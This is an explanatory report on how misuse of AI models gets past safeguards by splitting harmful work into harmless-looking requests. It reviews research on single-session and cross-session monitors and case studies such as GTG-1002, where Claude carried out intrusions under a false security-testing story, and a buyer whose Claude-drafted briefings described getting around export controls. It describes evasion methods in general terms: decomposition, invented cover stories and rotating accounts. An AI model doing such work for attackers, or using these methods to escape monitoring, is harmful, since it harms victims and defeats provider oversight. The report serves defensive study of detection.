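# Recognizing harmful operations built from harmless-looking AI assistance

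## Why separate harmless requests can add up to harm

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, try to keep those models from helping with crimes, cyberattacks and weapons. They train the models to refuse harmful requests and run separate software that screens conversations. Both safeguards work best when the harm is visible in the conversation. But a large project consists of many small jobs, most of them dull, and someone who brings them to a model one at a time may never ask for anything a reasonable person would refuse. The company then has to pick out a few harmful projects from a great many harmless ones that look the same.

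Suppose a user asks a chatbot, on four different days, to translate a German paper on underwater acoustic sensors, find recent literature on the subject, fix a bug in a scraper (a program that collects text from web pages) and list the companies and institutes in the field. A doctoral student in ocean engineering might ask for all of this in the first month of a thesis, as might a journalist looking into who sells sensors to navies. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weak points, could use the same help to learn what outsiders can find out about a client in the sonar business. An intelligence officer choosing whom to recruit or which networks to enter would also want this help, and could ask for it in the same words as the other three. AI companies have published cases of state employees using chatbots for office work of this sort.

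A *session* is one conversation, or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser). It has no memory of other sessions unless the service adds it. An *account* is the identity under which a service records sessions. An *operation* is a set of activities that one person or group directs at one aim, possibly across many sessions and accounts. *Components* are pieces of information, text or code that an operation needs and that are harmless or ambiguous alone, such as the translated paper and the repaired scraper. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into components and requesting them separately. Most people do this for innocent reasons, since it is the normal way to complete a long task with a chatbot.

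### Content, connection and purpose

A company that received the four requests would want to know whether their content helps someone cause harm, whether the requests belong together, and what the person making them wants. These questions are easy to confuse, but even a perfect answer to one does not answer the others.

The repaired scraper collects names from staff pages no matter who runs it, so even if the company knew exactly what each answer made possible, it could not tell from the content alone whether the use would be harmful. Components of this kind are *dual-use*, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and an ordinary user somewhere is asking for the same one (a *matched benign request*). Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built their study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, around such requests, and they point out that better classification of a single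 request cannot solve the problem. The company may turn away the student if it refuses and supply the officer if it answers.

To connect requests, a service needs *linkage*, which is evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group, such as a shared login or similar timing and routing. The service may mistake several colleagues who share an account for one person, or one person with five accounts for several people. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers one party pools, and they prove that request records alone cannot always reveal the pooling. Even if linkage were perfect and the company knew that one person had made all four requests about acoustic sensors, that person could still be the student.

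Anyone can write "I am a student" at the top of a request, whatever their purpose. Isak and Dressman (2026) conclude in *Magnet*, a proposal for a detection system, that a company should track what a user has obtained separately from what the user says it is for, because users can change a stated reason more easily than they can disguise working code. That seems right, but tracking what users obtain still doesn't reveal their purpose, since the student and the officer finish with the same components.

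In a laboratory, researchers can fix the purpose by writing it into the request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle dual-use tasks, uses sets of requests in which the task, field and level of detail stay constant while the purpose changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. The model should help fully in the benign case, give limited help in the ambiguous one, and refuse or redirect a request that would directly support harm. This standard is sensible when the purpose is visible to the model. The four requests about acoustic sensors include no stated purpose, so at best they count as ambiguous, and the student gets limited help as well.

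Even knowing a user's purpose for certain would not be enough to judge the risk of harm. A company that knew a user was an intelligence officer would still not know which other accounts the officer used, or whether a particular translation was for the officer's agency or for a child's homework. And an honest penetration tester may ask for code that would do real damage if someone stole it.

### Monitors and how to score them

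*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction between a user and a model and flags anything harmful. A *single-session monitor* judges one session without seeing any other. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard kind, in which a language model reads the current session and scores how suspicious it is. A *cross-session monitor* combines evidence from several sessions, from one account or many. It is meant to address an asymmetry that Isak and Dressman describe: the model starts each conversation afresh, while the user keeps everything from earlier ones.

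Such monitors produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the company acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful operations but also flags more legitimate users. Four numbers describe the result. The counts below are invented and assume a service with 10,000 accounts, where each harmful operation uses one account.

| | Monitor flags the account | Monitor passes the account | Total |
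|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful operations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate users | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful operations that the monitor catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate users, sessions or requests that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900 users, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. The *base rate* is the share of all users or sessions that belong to harmful operations, here 1%. So although this monitor wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate users, more than half of the users it flags are legitimate. That share rises as harmful operations get rarer.

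Published scores can depend on how common misuse is in the test set. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in the test sets that researchers build to study it. They therefore avoid the F1 score, a popular measure that combines recall with precision and so shifts with the proportion of harmful cases in the test. Instead, they report the recall that a monitor reaches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts, which makes monitors comparable with each other. A 10% rate would be high for a working service. Applied to the accounts in the table, it would put 990 legitimate users under suspicion.

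### Where the idea came from

The concern that separate harmless requests can add up to harm is nearly as old as public chatbots. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) called such requests "mosaic prompts", and two papers in the summer of 2024 made the problem measurable.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, started from a complaint about how people tested safety. The usual test asked whether a model had produced a forbidden output, yes or no. They called an attacker who wants that output a security adversary. An *inferential adversary* wants to know something, and does not care whether any single answer looks forbidden so long as the answers together let the adversary work it out. Safety against the inferential adversary is then a matter of degree, and the paper gives a formula for it. Let p be the probability that the adversary assigns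 to the correct answer of a forbidden question before talking to the model, and q the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

q × log(q / p).

The logarithm measures how far the adversary's belief has moved, and multiplying by q reduces the score for movements that leave the adversary ignorant. Increases from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

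In the experiment, a small model acted as the adversary and questioned a larger one, with a safety filter on the larger model's inputs and outputs. The test questions came from a multiple-choice set on hazardous biology and chemistry, and the researchers kept only those that the filter itself classed as unsafe. Asking in harmless-looking pieces leaked more than a well-known jailbreak (wording designed to make a model drop its refusals) and set off the filter less often. The paper's theoretical half bears more directly on what a company can do. It shows that withholding answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more, can guarantee a limit on leakage. But this also withholds answers from people with good reasons to ask, and the researchers prove that any defense that limits leakage, as they define it, involves a trade-off of this sort.

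In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied how a person could combine a capable model that refuses malicious requests with a weak model that complies with them. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but innocent part, which the capable model will do, and an easy but malicious part, which the weak model can do. In one test, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither did much better than 3% alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 graded the results and another model wrote the tasks, but the gap is too large for that to account for it. The capable model only wrote sound code on request, which its developer would not count as a failure, so even careful testing of one model at a time will not reveal the problem.

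### The case for memory across sessions

In June 2025, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues concluded in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a company needs *stateful defenses*, which are safeguards that monitor a user's earlier requests as well as the current one. To show that the threat was real, they cited a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas.

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel. The driver, an active-duty US Army soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, had used ChatGPT to plan the blast. The county's sheriff called it "the first incident that I am aware of on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT helped someone build a device, as Singh (2025) reported for Reuters in *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say*. Citing the Associated Press report *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT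 to plan* (2025), Brown and colleagues list three topics he asked about: explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They stress that he did not ask how to build a bomb, and argue that each request looks harmless alone but that together they add up to harm.

Other details of the case fit the argument less well. *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (ABC News, 2025) reports that, according to police, he also tried to work out how much explosive he needed and whether a gunshot would ignite it. For *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025), a reporter put his 22 questions to ChatGPT again. It answered 21 and declined one, about making sure that the material went off. The computer scientist Emma Pierson told the newspaper that some of the answers were clearly ones a model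 should not give. It is also unclear whether memory across sessions would have made a difference. *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he asked more than 17 of the questions within an hour, but does not specify whether he asked them in one conversation or several. If it was one, a single-session monitor would have had access to all of those questions.

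The case better illustrates how purpose stays hidden. Exploding rifle targets are sold commercially, and a hobbyist might well ask where to buy them and what sets them off. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given publicly available information and had warned against illegal activity, and the sheriff doubted that the questions could have raised any flag beforehand. Even Livelsberger's own plans were unsettled. According to ABC News, he had considered a site at the Grand Canyon instead, and he wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone but himself. Seven bystanders had minor injuries, and he was the only person who died.

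A second example from Brown and colleagues supports their argument better. OpenAI had reported on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a model at each step of the recruitment process. A cover letter or a practice interview answer contains almost nothing for a monitor to flag, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many sequences of requests.

*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* precisely defines the contest between attacker and company. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with safeguards, and wants to complete a harmful task undetected. The attacker's benefit, called *misuse uplift*, is the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone. The company can track each user's requests under a stable account, and wants to block the attacker without disrupting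 other users.

Questions used to measure uplift must meet three conditions. They must be too hard for the weak model, or there is nothing to gain. Strong models with safety training must refuse them, or the attacker has no reason to split them up. Strong models without that training must be able to answer them. Existing question sets failed the second condition, with two Claude models answering more than 99.9% of one leading collection of hazardous questions. About 1% of the newly generated candidates passed every filter, which left fifty questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity. Uplift also depended heavily on what the attacker already had. When the attacker had a particular strong open-weight model (a model anyone can download and run), help from GPT-5 added nothing measurable on the biology questions.

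Brown and colleagues found that monitors detect misuse from individual prompts poorly but better than chance, so "impossibility", their word for the problem, is too strong. They scored each monitor on how well it ranked harmful items above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single pieces of decomposed questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. They then built a monitor that keeps up to thirty of a user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. This raised the trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping earlier prompts seems to help most when the monitor can reason about them. Attackers who adapted to the defense could still increase its false alarms.

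That experiment labeled a fragment harmful if it came from a question that safety-trained models refuse, and safe if it came from a hazardous-knowledge question that they answer. The monitor was therefore learning to trace a fragment back to its parent question. No user in the data had a purpose, so the scores don't measure how often such a monitor would flag a biologist who needed the same fragment for legitimate work.

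The design also assumes that the company can tie every session to one user. Brown and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but they answer that new accounts cost money, take effort to set up, and may leave traces. They add that Anthropic had already disrupted an espionage campaign that was split into smaller tasks, in part by finding and banning the accounts involved.

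## Intrusions presented as security testing

Anthropic disclosed that espionage campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labels GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs, to break into computer networks. Its roughly thirty targets, in several countries, included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

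### Who did the work

The operators chose a target and entered it into a framework they had built, which assigned work to many copies of Claude and collected the results. After that, they mostly reviewed the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours surveying a network, finding a flaw and using it to get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes choosing which data to take. The operators also decided when to use stolen passwords, and they had to check Claude's work because it sometimes reported passwords that failed or presented public information as a secret discovery.

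Those percentages leave out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this and that it was the hardest part (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He estimated that the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

The framework split the attacks into small technical tasks, and the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation. This is more plausible for the early tasks than for the later ones. Penetration testers scan networks for weak points every day, and the group mostly used the same open-source tools. But Claude also copied tables of user accounts, created a hidden account for later access and sorted stolen records by their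 value as intelligence. A careful reader of a single session might well have doubted that a client had ordered this. GTG-1002 is therefore only partly a case of harm built from harmless components, because some of the components looked acceptable only to someone who believed the cover story.

### From one alert to many accounts

Anthropic's report says little about how the company noticed the campaign, except that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more detail in December 2025. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he describes several automated systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write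 to recognize malicious code. One of these systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Graham did not specify which one, so it is unclear whether the alert came from a single session or a combination of several. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists partners and public sources, alongside the company's own tools, as sources of leads.

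Over the next ten days, investigators expanded their search from the alert and banned accounts as they found them. Graham told the committee that the attackers had used a network of many accounts, each running separate copies of Claude on parts of the attacks against different targets. The investigators used Claude to process the enormous amount of data.

Anthropic has said more about how it identified the group than about how it linked the accounts to each other. It cited the infrastructure the group connected through and targets that matched the Chinese state's known interests. The usage logs also showed regular working hours. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Shared infrastructure and matching hours could also link accounts, and investigators probably used them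 that way. They would not help distinguish spies from testers, though, because a legitimate security firm in Shanghai would keep the same hours.

Nobody had to recognize the whole operation at the start. One alert was enough to get people looking, which is encouraging for a company whose monitors are weak. Suppose a monitor has only a 2% chance of flagging any one session of an operation, and the operation needs 200 sessions. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is

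1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

But the same arithmetic applies to honest people who use the service heavily. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of a penetration tester's sessions, a tester who also runs 200 sessions has an 87% chance of at least one flag. These rates are invented, and real flags are seldom independent. Since sustained activity makes both intruders and professional testers more likely to be flagged, telling them apart depends mostly on the investigation after the alert.

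At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where they were connecting from, broken the attack into parts that looked benign, and deceived the model about the purpose. Magaziner thought a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. That rule would have caught GTG-1002 on its first day, but it would also have flagged every penetration tester on the service. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco security researcher Nick Biasini said he had hoped models would offer more protection, but thought them "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities or stage mock attacks as a job.

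### What outsiders could check

Many security researchers were unhappy with Anthropic's report. Reports on intrusions usually include *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as network addresses that other defenders can look for in their own systems, but Anthropic published none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing to act on and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticizes the lack of indicators, and a consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

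Others doubted how much the AI had done by itself (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in. Anthropic's web summary had also put the peak at thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The difference matters if defenders use speed to detect attackers, because plenty of ordinary software sends a few requests per second.

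Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI labs. Klein largely agreed with the critics about autonomy, saying that the operation was not fully automatic and still needed a human operator.

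The private sharing addresses Beaumont's complaint only for the companies that received the indicators. Anthropic also did not publish how many legitimate security professionals the same systems flagged in those weeks, which is a more serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether a provider can tell intruders from testers. The case shows that the company caught one large operation, but not what share of its alerts were correct.

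Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the group wanted people to see what it could do. This is speculation, and Claude's skill at coding is a simpler explanation for the choice. But if Saade is right, the case is poor evidence that a provider would catch a group trying harder to stay hidden.

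### A bug-bounty hunter who was also an extortionist

GTG-1002 pretended to do security testing, but a criminal described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) may have actually done some. This person is a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to leak it unless they pay. The affiliate used Claude during a break-in at a software vendor and took data from thousands of the vendor's customers. The affiliate also claimed to have collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a platform for *bug bounties*, which are rewards that companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws. By this account, the money came from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic does not name the companies, and the account rests on the affiliate's own claim. It is plausible,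 since someone who finds a flaw can both report it and exploit it.

If the claim is true, sorting users into researchers and intruders cannot work, because this person acted as both toward the same companies. A session in which Claude helped to find a flaw could have led to the report, the extortion or both. If a provider had asked for proof of honest work, this person could have supplied two genuine payment records from HackerOne.

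It makes more sense to treat authorization as covering particular actions on particular systems for a limited time. A bounty program lets outsiders look for certain flaws and report them, but it doesn't let them copy the customer database, regardless of who they are or how many flaws they have reported before. On this view, the affiliate stopped being a researcher when they took a specific action, which a provider might or might not see.

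Anthropic's September report describes a similar overlap in a group of Chinese-speaking operators labeled GTG-10007. Two were undergraduates studying computing, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security. With Claude's help, the group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab, as a professional vulnerability researcher would. The same research produced working attacks on several families of network appliances. Separately, the group tried to exploit those appliances on the networks of government organizations. A company that saw only the lab sessions would have had little reason to ban anyone, so linking them to the attempts on government networks mattered.

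### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks for patterns across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts. They are only some of the accounts banned that year, chosen because there was enough detail to classify what each user had done. The researchers summarized each account's activity and identified the techniques in it using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

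They then gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score. It adds together three things: the threat that the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Adding is a deliberate departure from the traditional formula,

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact,

in which a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. Guru and colleagues did not want that. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. The user has no bad intent, so a product would come to zero, but Anthropic would still want to know about the program. The resulting score measures how concerning a case is, and the researchers stress that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure guilt. A professional who builds powerful attack code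 for a paying client could earn points for the model's contribution and for potential impact.

Most of the banned users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools for an attack, usually malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. More than half used it to collect data from a compromised machine. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for *lateral movement*, which means moving from one machine in a network to others. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the technique that best predicted a high score.

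The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, but requests to build tools became less common. Requests that suggest a user is already inside someone's network, such as listing its accounts or automating the removal of data, became more common. Guru and colleagues conclude that banned users were moving toward live operations without becoming more skilled.

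Skill was a poor guide to risk. The researchers' rating of technical sophistication had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used had a similar correlation, 0.27. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The researchers think it stood out because of *orchestration*, meaning that it connected the model to tools and let the model carry out successive stages of an attack, choosing each next step itself. Low-skilled users can now build or download such systems, so the researchers expect orchestration to separate high from low risk better than skill does.

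This is a reasonable reading of GTG-1002, but the study gives it less support than the large sample suggests. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so they could not count it across the 832 accounts as they counted lateral movement. The argument rests largely on one striking case. The score also rises with the model's contribution, so users who hand more of an attack to the model will tend to score higher for that reason alone. And orchestration may not stay distinctive for long. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously.

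### What banned accounts can't reveal

All 832 accounts belong to people Anthropic caught. If skilled operators who do serious damage are also the best at escaping notice, they are missing from the data, and skill will look less important than it is. Better detection could also explain some of the rise in risk, because a company that gets better at spotting live break-ins will ban more accounts for them even if the number of break-ins stays the same. Guru and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't estimate the size of the effect. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques that went with high scores, so a repeat of the study would probably find more of those techniques even if attackers used them no more often.

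Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) studied prompt logs that attackers had exposed by mistake, and found that existing skill still largely determined what attackers achieved with AI. The study is a partial check because it did not depend on an AI company's bans. Its disagreement with Anthropic may be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic scored how worrying the model's help was, whether or not the attack worked.

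The study also has no comparison group of legitimate testers, and this matters more for detection. Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score among people already known to be malicious. To use it as a marker of malice, a company would have to know how often honest professionals ask for the same thing. Suppose that 10,000 of them use the service and that 5% ask for help with lateral movement in the course of a contracted test. That makes 500 honest accounts next to the 54 banned ones. If a monitor flagged everyone who made such a request, its precision would be

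54 / (54 + 500) ≈ 10%.

The 10,000 and the 5% are invented, and the true figures could be far lower or higher. Anthropic could estimate them from its own records. Until it does, investigators can use the study to decide which malicious accounts to look at first, but not to identify which accounts are malicious.

### Signals that could separate an intrusion from a contracted test

A contracted penetration test and an intrusion can involve the same flaws and even the same software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes real intrusions by attackers who used AI penetration-testing frameworks, so a provider that recognizes such a framework still doesn't know whether a tester or an attacker is running it. Five other signals look more useful than the presence of a framework.

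| Signal | Contracted test | Intrusions in these cases | What the AI provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | A client agrees to the systems, methods and dates | GTG-1002 falsely claimed to be testing defenses | The claim, but usually not the contract |
| Real targets | Systems that the client owns or may have tested | About thirty organizations in several countries | Names and addresses that appear in sessions |
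| Stolen data | Usually just enough to prove access | Whole databases, sorted for value or held for ransom | Data that passes through the model |
| Tempo | Fast if the tester uses automation | Several requests per second; some break-ins took hours | Nearly all of it, account by account |
| Persistence | Access ends with the contract | Hidden accounts and access passed to other teams | Setup, if the model does it, but seldom later use |

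Knowing whether a test was authorized would settle most cases, but authorization is the hardest thing for an AI provider to confirm from its own service. The contract is between the tester and the client, and anyone can claim to have one. Anthropic has begun to route some higher-risk dual-use work through a program that verifies security professionals, but verifying a person does not show that a particular client agreed to a particular test. The person using an account may not even be its owner. ShinyHunters affiliates ran some attacks with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A provider could ask the targeted organization whether it hired a tester, but that would reveal a customer's activity to a third party based only on a suspicion.

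Speed is the easiest signal to see and among the least informative. A few requests per second show that software is doing the work, but honest testers use software too. For example, CyberScoop reported that an AI tool from the startup XBOW reached the top of bug-bounty leaderboards in 2025. Speed is more useful for judging how quickly a provider must act. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a warning after two weeks would come far too late to prevent the theft.

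The list of targets becomes informative once a provider has linked the accounts. Each GTG-1002 account could have passed for a tester with one client, but together the accounts had thirty targets, including government agencies in several countries, which is harder to explain as testing. A large testing firm might have that many clients, but it would be a known business that could name them. Researchers have since tested software that clusters related accounts automatically, which could let providers see the full list of targets at the start of an investigation instead of the end.

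Stolen data is probably the strongest sign that a provider can observe directly. A tester may need to show that they could access a customer database, but has little reason to copy all of it, and even less reason to have a model rank the contents by intelligence value. In the GTG-1002 case, the model took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic treated as evidence that the model was analyzing stolen material. This sign appears only after the victim has lost the data, and the provider won't see it if the attacker copies files without passing them through the model.

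Lasting access can also suggest a real attack, but a hidden account proves little on its own, because some contracted tests include setting one up to find out whether the client's staff will notice. It is stronger evidence if someone is still using the account after the test should have ended, or if another team takes it over, as Anthropic believes happened after some of the GTG-1002 break-ins. By then the traffic may no longer involve the AI service, and the victim is better placed than the provider to see it.

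## Intelligence gathering and procurement done as ordinary office work

An intruder eventually needs help that a contracted security tester seldom asks for, such as sorting a stolen database. Someone who gathers intelligence from public sources or buys equipment for an army may never make such a revealing request, because the work consists of searching, translating, writing emails and filling in forms.

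### Five groups in 2024

On February 14, 2024, OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five groups with ties to governments, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) briefly lists what the groups had asked for, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day, gives more detail.

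Many of the requests were routine. Forest Blizzard, a group that Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and asked for help with basic file-handling scripts. Salmon Typhoon, from China, translated technical papers, fixed coding errors and looked up intelligence agencies and prominent people, much as anyone would use a search engine. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, asked which think tanks and experts work on the North Korean nuclear program, as a journalist new to the subject would. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, made requests that were harder to excuse. It drafted an email meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it controlled, and asked how to disable antivirus software.

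Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 hostile groups, collected the activity from infrastructure it already knew these five groups used and passed the information to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore did not have to identify the users from their questions. A question about radar would have proved nothing by itself, but it looked like reconnaissance once Microsoft had tied the account to Russian military intelligence. Neither company disclosed whether OpenAI's own systems had flagged any of the accounts beforehand.

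OpenAI concluded at the time that its models gave attackers only "limited, incremental" help. GTG-1002 has since made that judgment obsolete, but companies still rely on knowledge from outside the chatbot to recognize misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker that used Google's Gemini model to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the attacker send phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up access) to all of those accounts. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up defense companies, technical job roles and salaries. Google wrote that this "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". Real recruiters need the same salary figures, and Google could tell the group apart from them because it already knew the group.

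### A sales pitch and a consulting offer

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes, in its "Peer Review" case, a set of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users, who told ChatGPT a good deal about their own work, searched for public information about American think tanks and about politicians in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They also uploaded screenshots of English-language documents for translation. Some of these documents announced protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Journalists covering foreign news might do the same tasks.

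But the users also asked ChatGPT for help with sales pitches that a newspaper would not have written. They asked it to describe a tool for monitoring social media, and to proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The user of another account in the set used ChatGPT to debug code for what seemed to be the same tool, and to produce an end-of-year performance review in which the user claimed to have written phishing emails for clients in China.

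OpenAI could not verify any of this, and a sales pitch is better evidence of what the seller wants to do than of how well the product works. OpenAI's rules forbid using its models for unauthorized monitoring of people, so the ban did not depend on whether an embassy ever received a report. The tool itself appeared to run on other companies' models, with ChatGPT used for paperwork and debugging.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case called "Silver Lining Playbook", which has no such document. A few accounts, again probably from China, asked where US federal agencies have their offices, which states have the most federal officials, and which online forums American finance professionals use. They looked up individuals, including Voice of America hosts, and drafted emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations with a Hong Kong firm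 called Nimbus Hub Consulting. One account also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video.

Each request has an ordinary explanation. Consulting firms pay people with government experience for advice, and headhunters flatter candidates and stay vague about the client. OpenAI was suspicious of the combination, because the users wanted every email to make the firm look legitimate, praise the recipient's background, offer good money for loosely described work and move the conversation quickly to a video call. Several governments had warned that foreign intelligence services recruit officials this way. OpenAI also thought the firm was a front, in part because the users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. The choice of characters is weak evidence, since many people from the mainland work in Hong Kong.

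OpenAI found "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment" but acknowledged that some requests resembled normal recruiting. It could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

The same OpenAI report also describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The status reports revealed a campaign against the government's critics that seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Much of it apparently ran without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned more about the campaign from this one user's editing requests than it learned about the much smaller Nimbus Hub operation from all of that operation's requests.

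### A buyer for Russian state customers

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case, labeled GTG-27006, in which a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods, probably for Russian government and defense customers. The user sought German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar-cell wafers, oxygen systems for aircrews, and encryption and other information technology. The user had also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

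Claude searched for suppliers, wrote emails in three languages asking for quotes, drafted specifications for government tenders and helped find prices for about forty items per tender. Purchasing departments do this every week, and Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane". The goods are ambiguous too, because a hospital treats patients no matter who funds it, and the buyer claimed that the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work.

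Looking at the purchases together would have helped a little. Someone who wants magnetometers, space-grade wafers and oxygen for aircrews probably serves aerospace or defense customers. But a distributor in India or Turkey might buy similar goods, and supplying one's own country's air force is legal. Anthropic needed to know who would receive the goods and whether the suppliers could legally send them to that recipient.

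Claude drafted briefings for the buyer's director that cited the European trade controls blocking direct supply and described the purchases as a way around them. The emails to suppliers obscured who the end user was but asked for delivery to Russia, a contradiction that a careful reader could notice without seeing any other session. "Individually mundane" fits the searches, quotes and tenders but not the briefings. A good single-session monitor that read one of the briefings would have had grounds to flag it.

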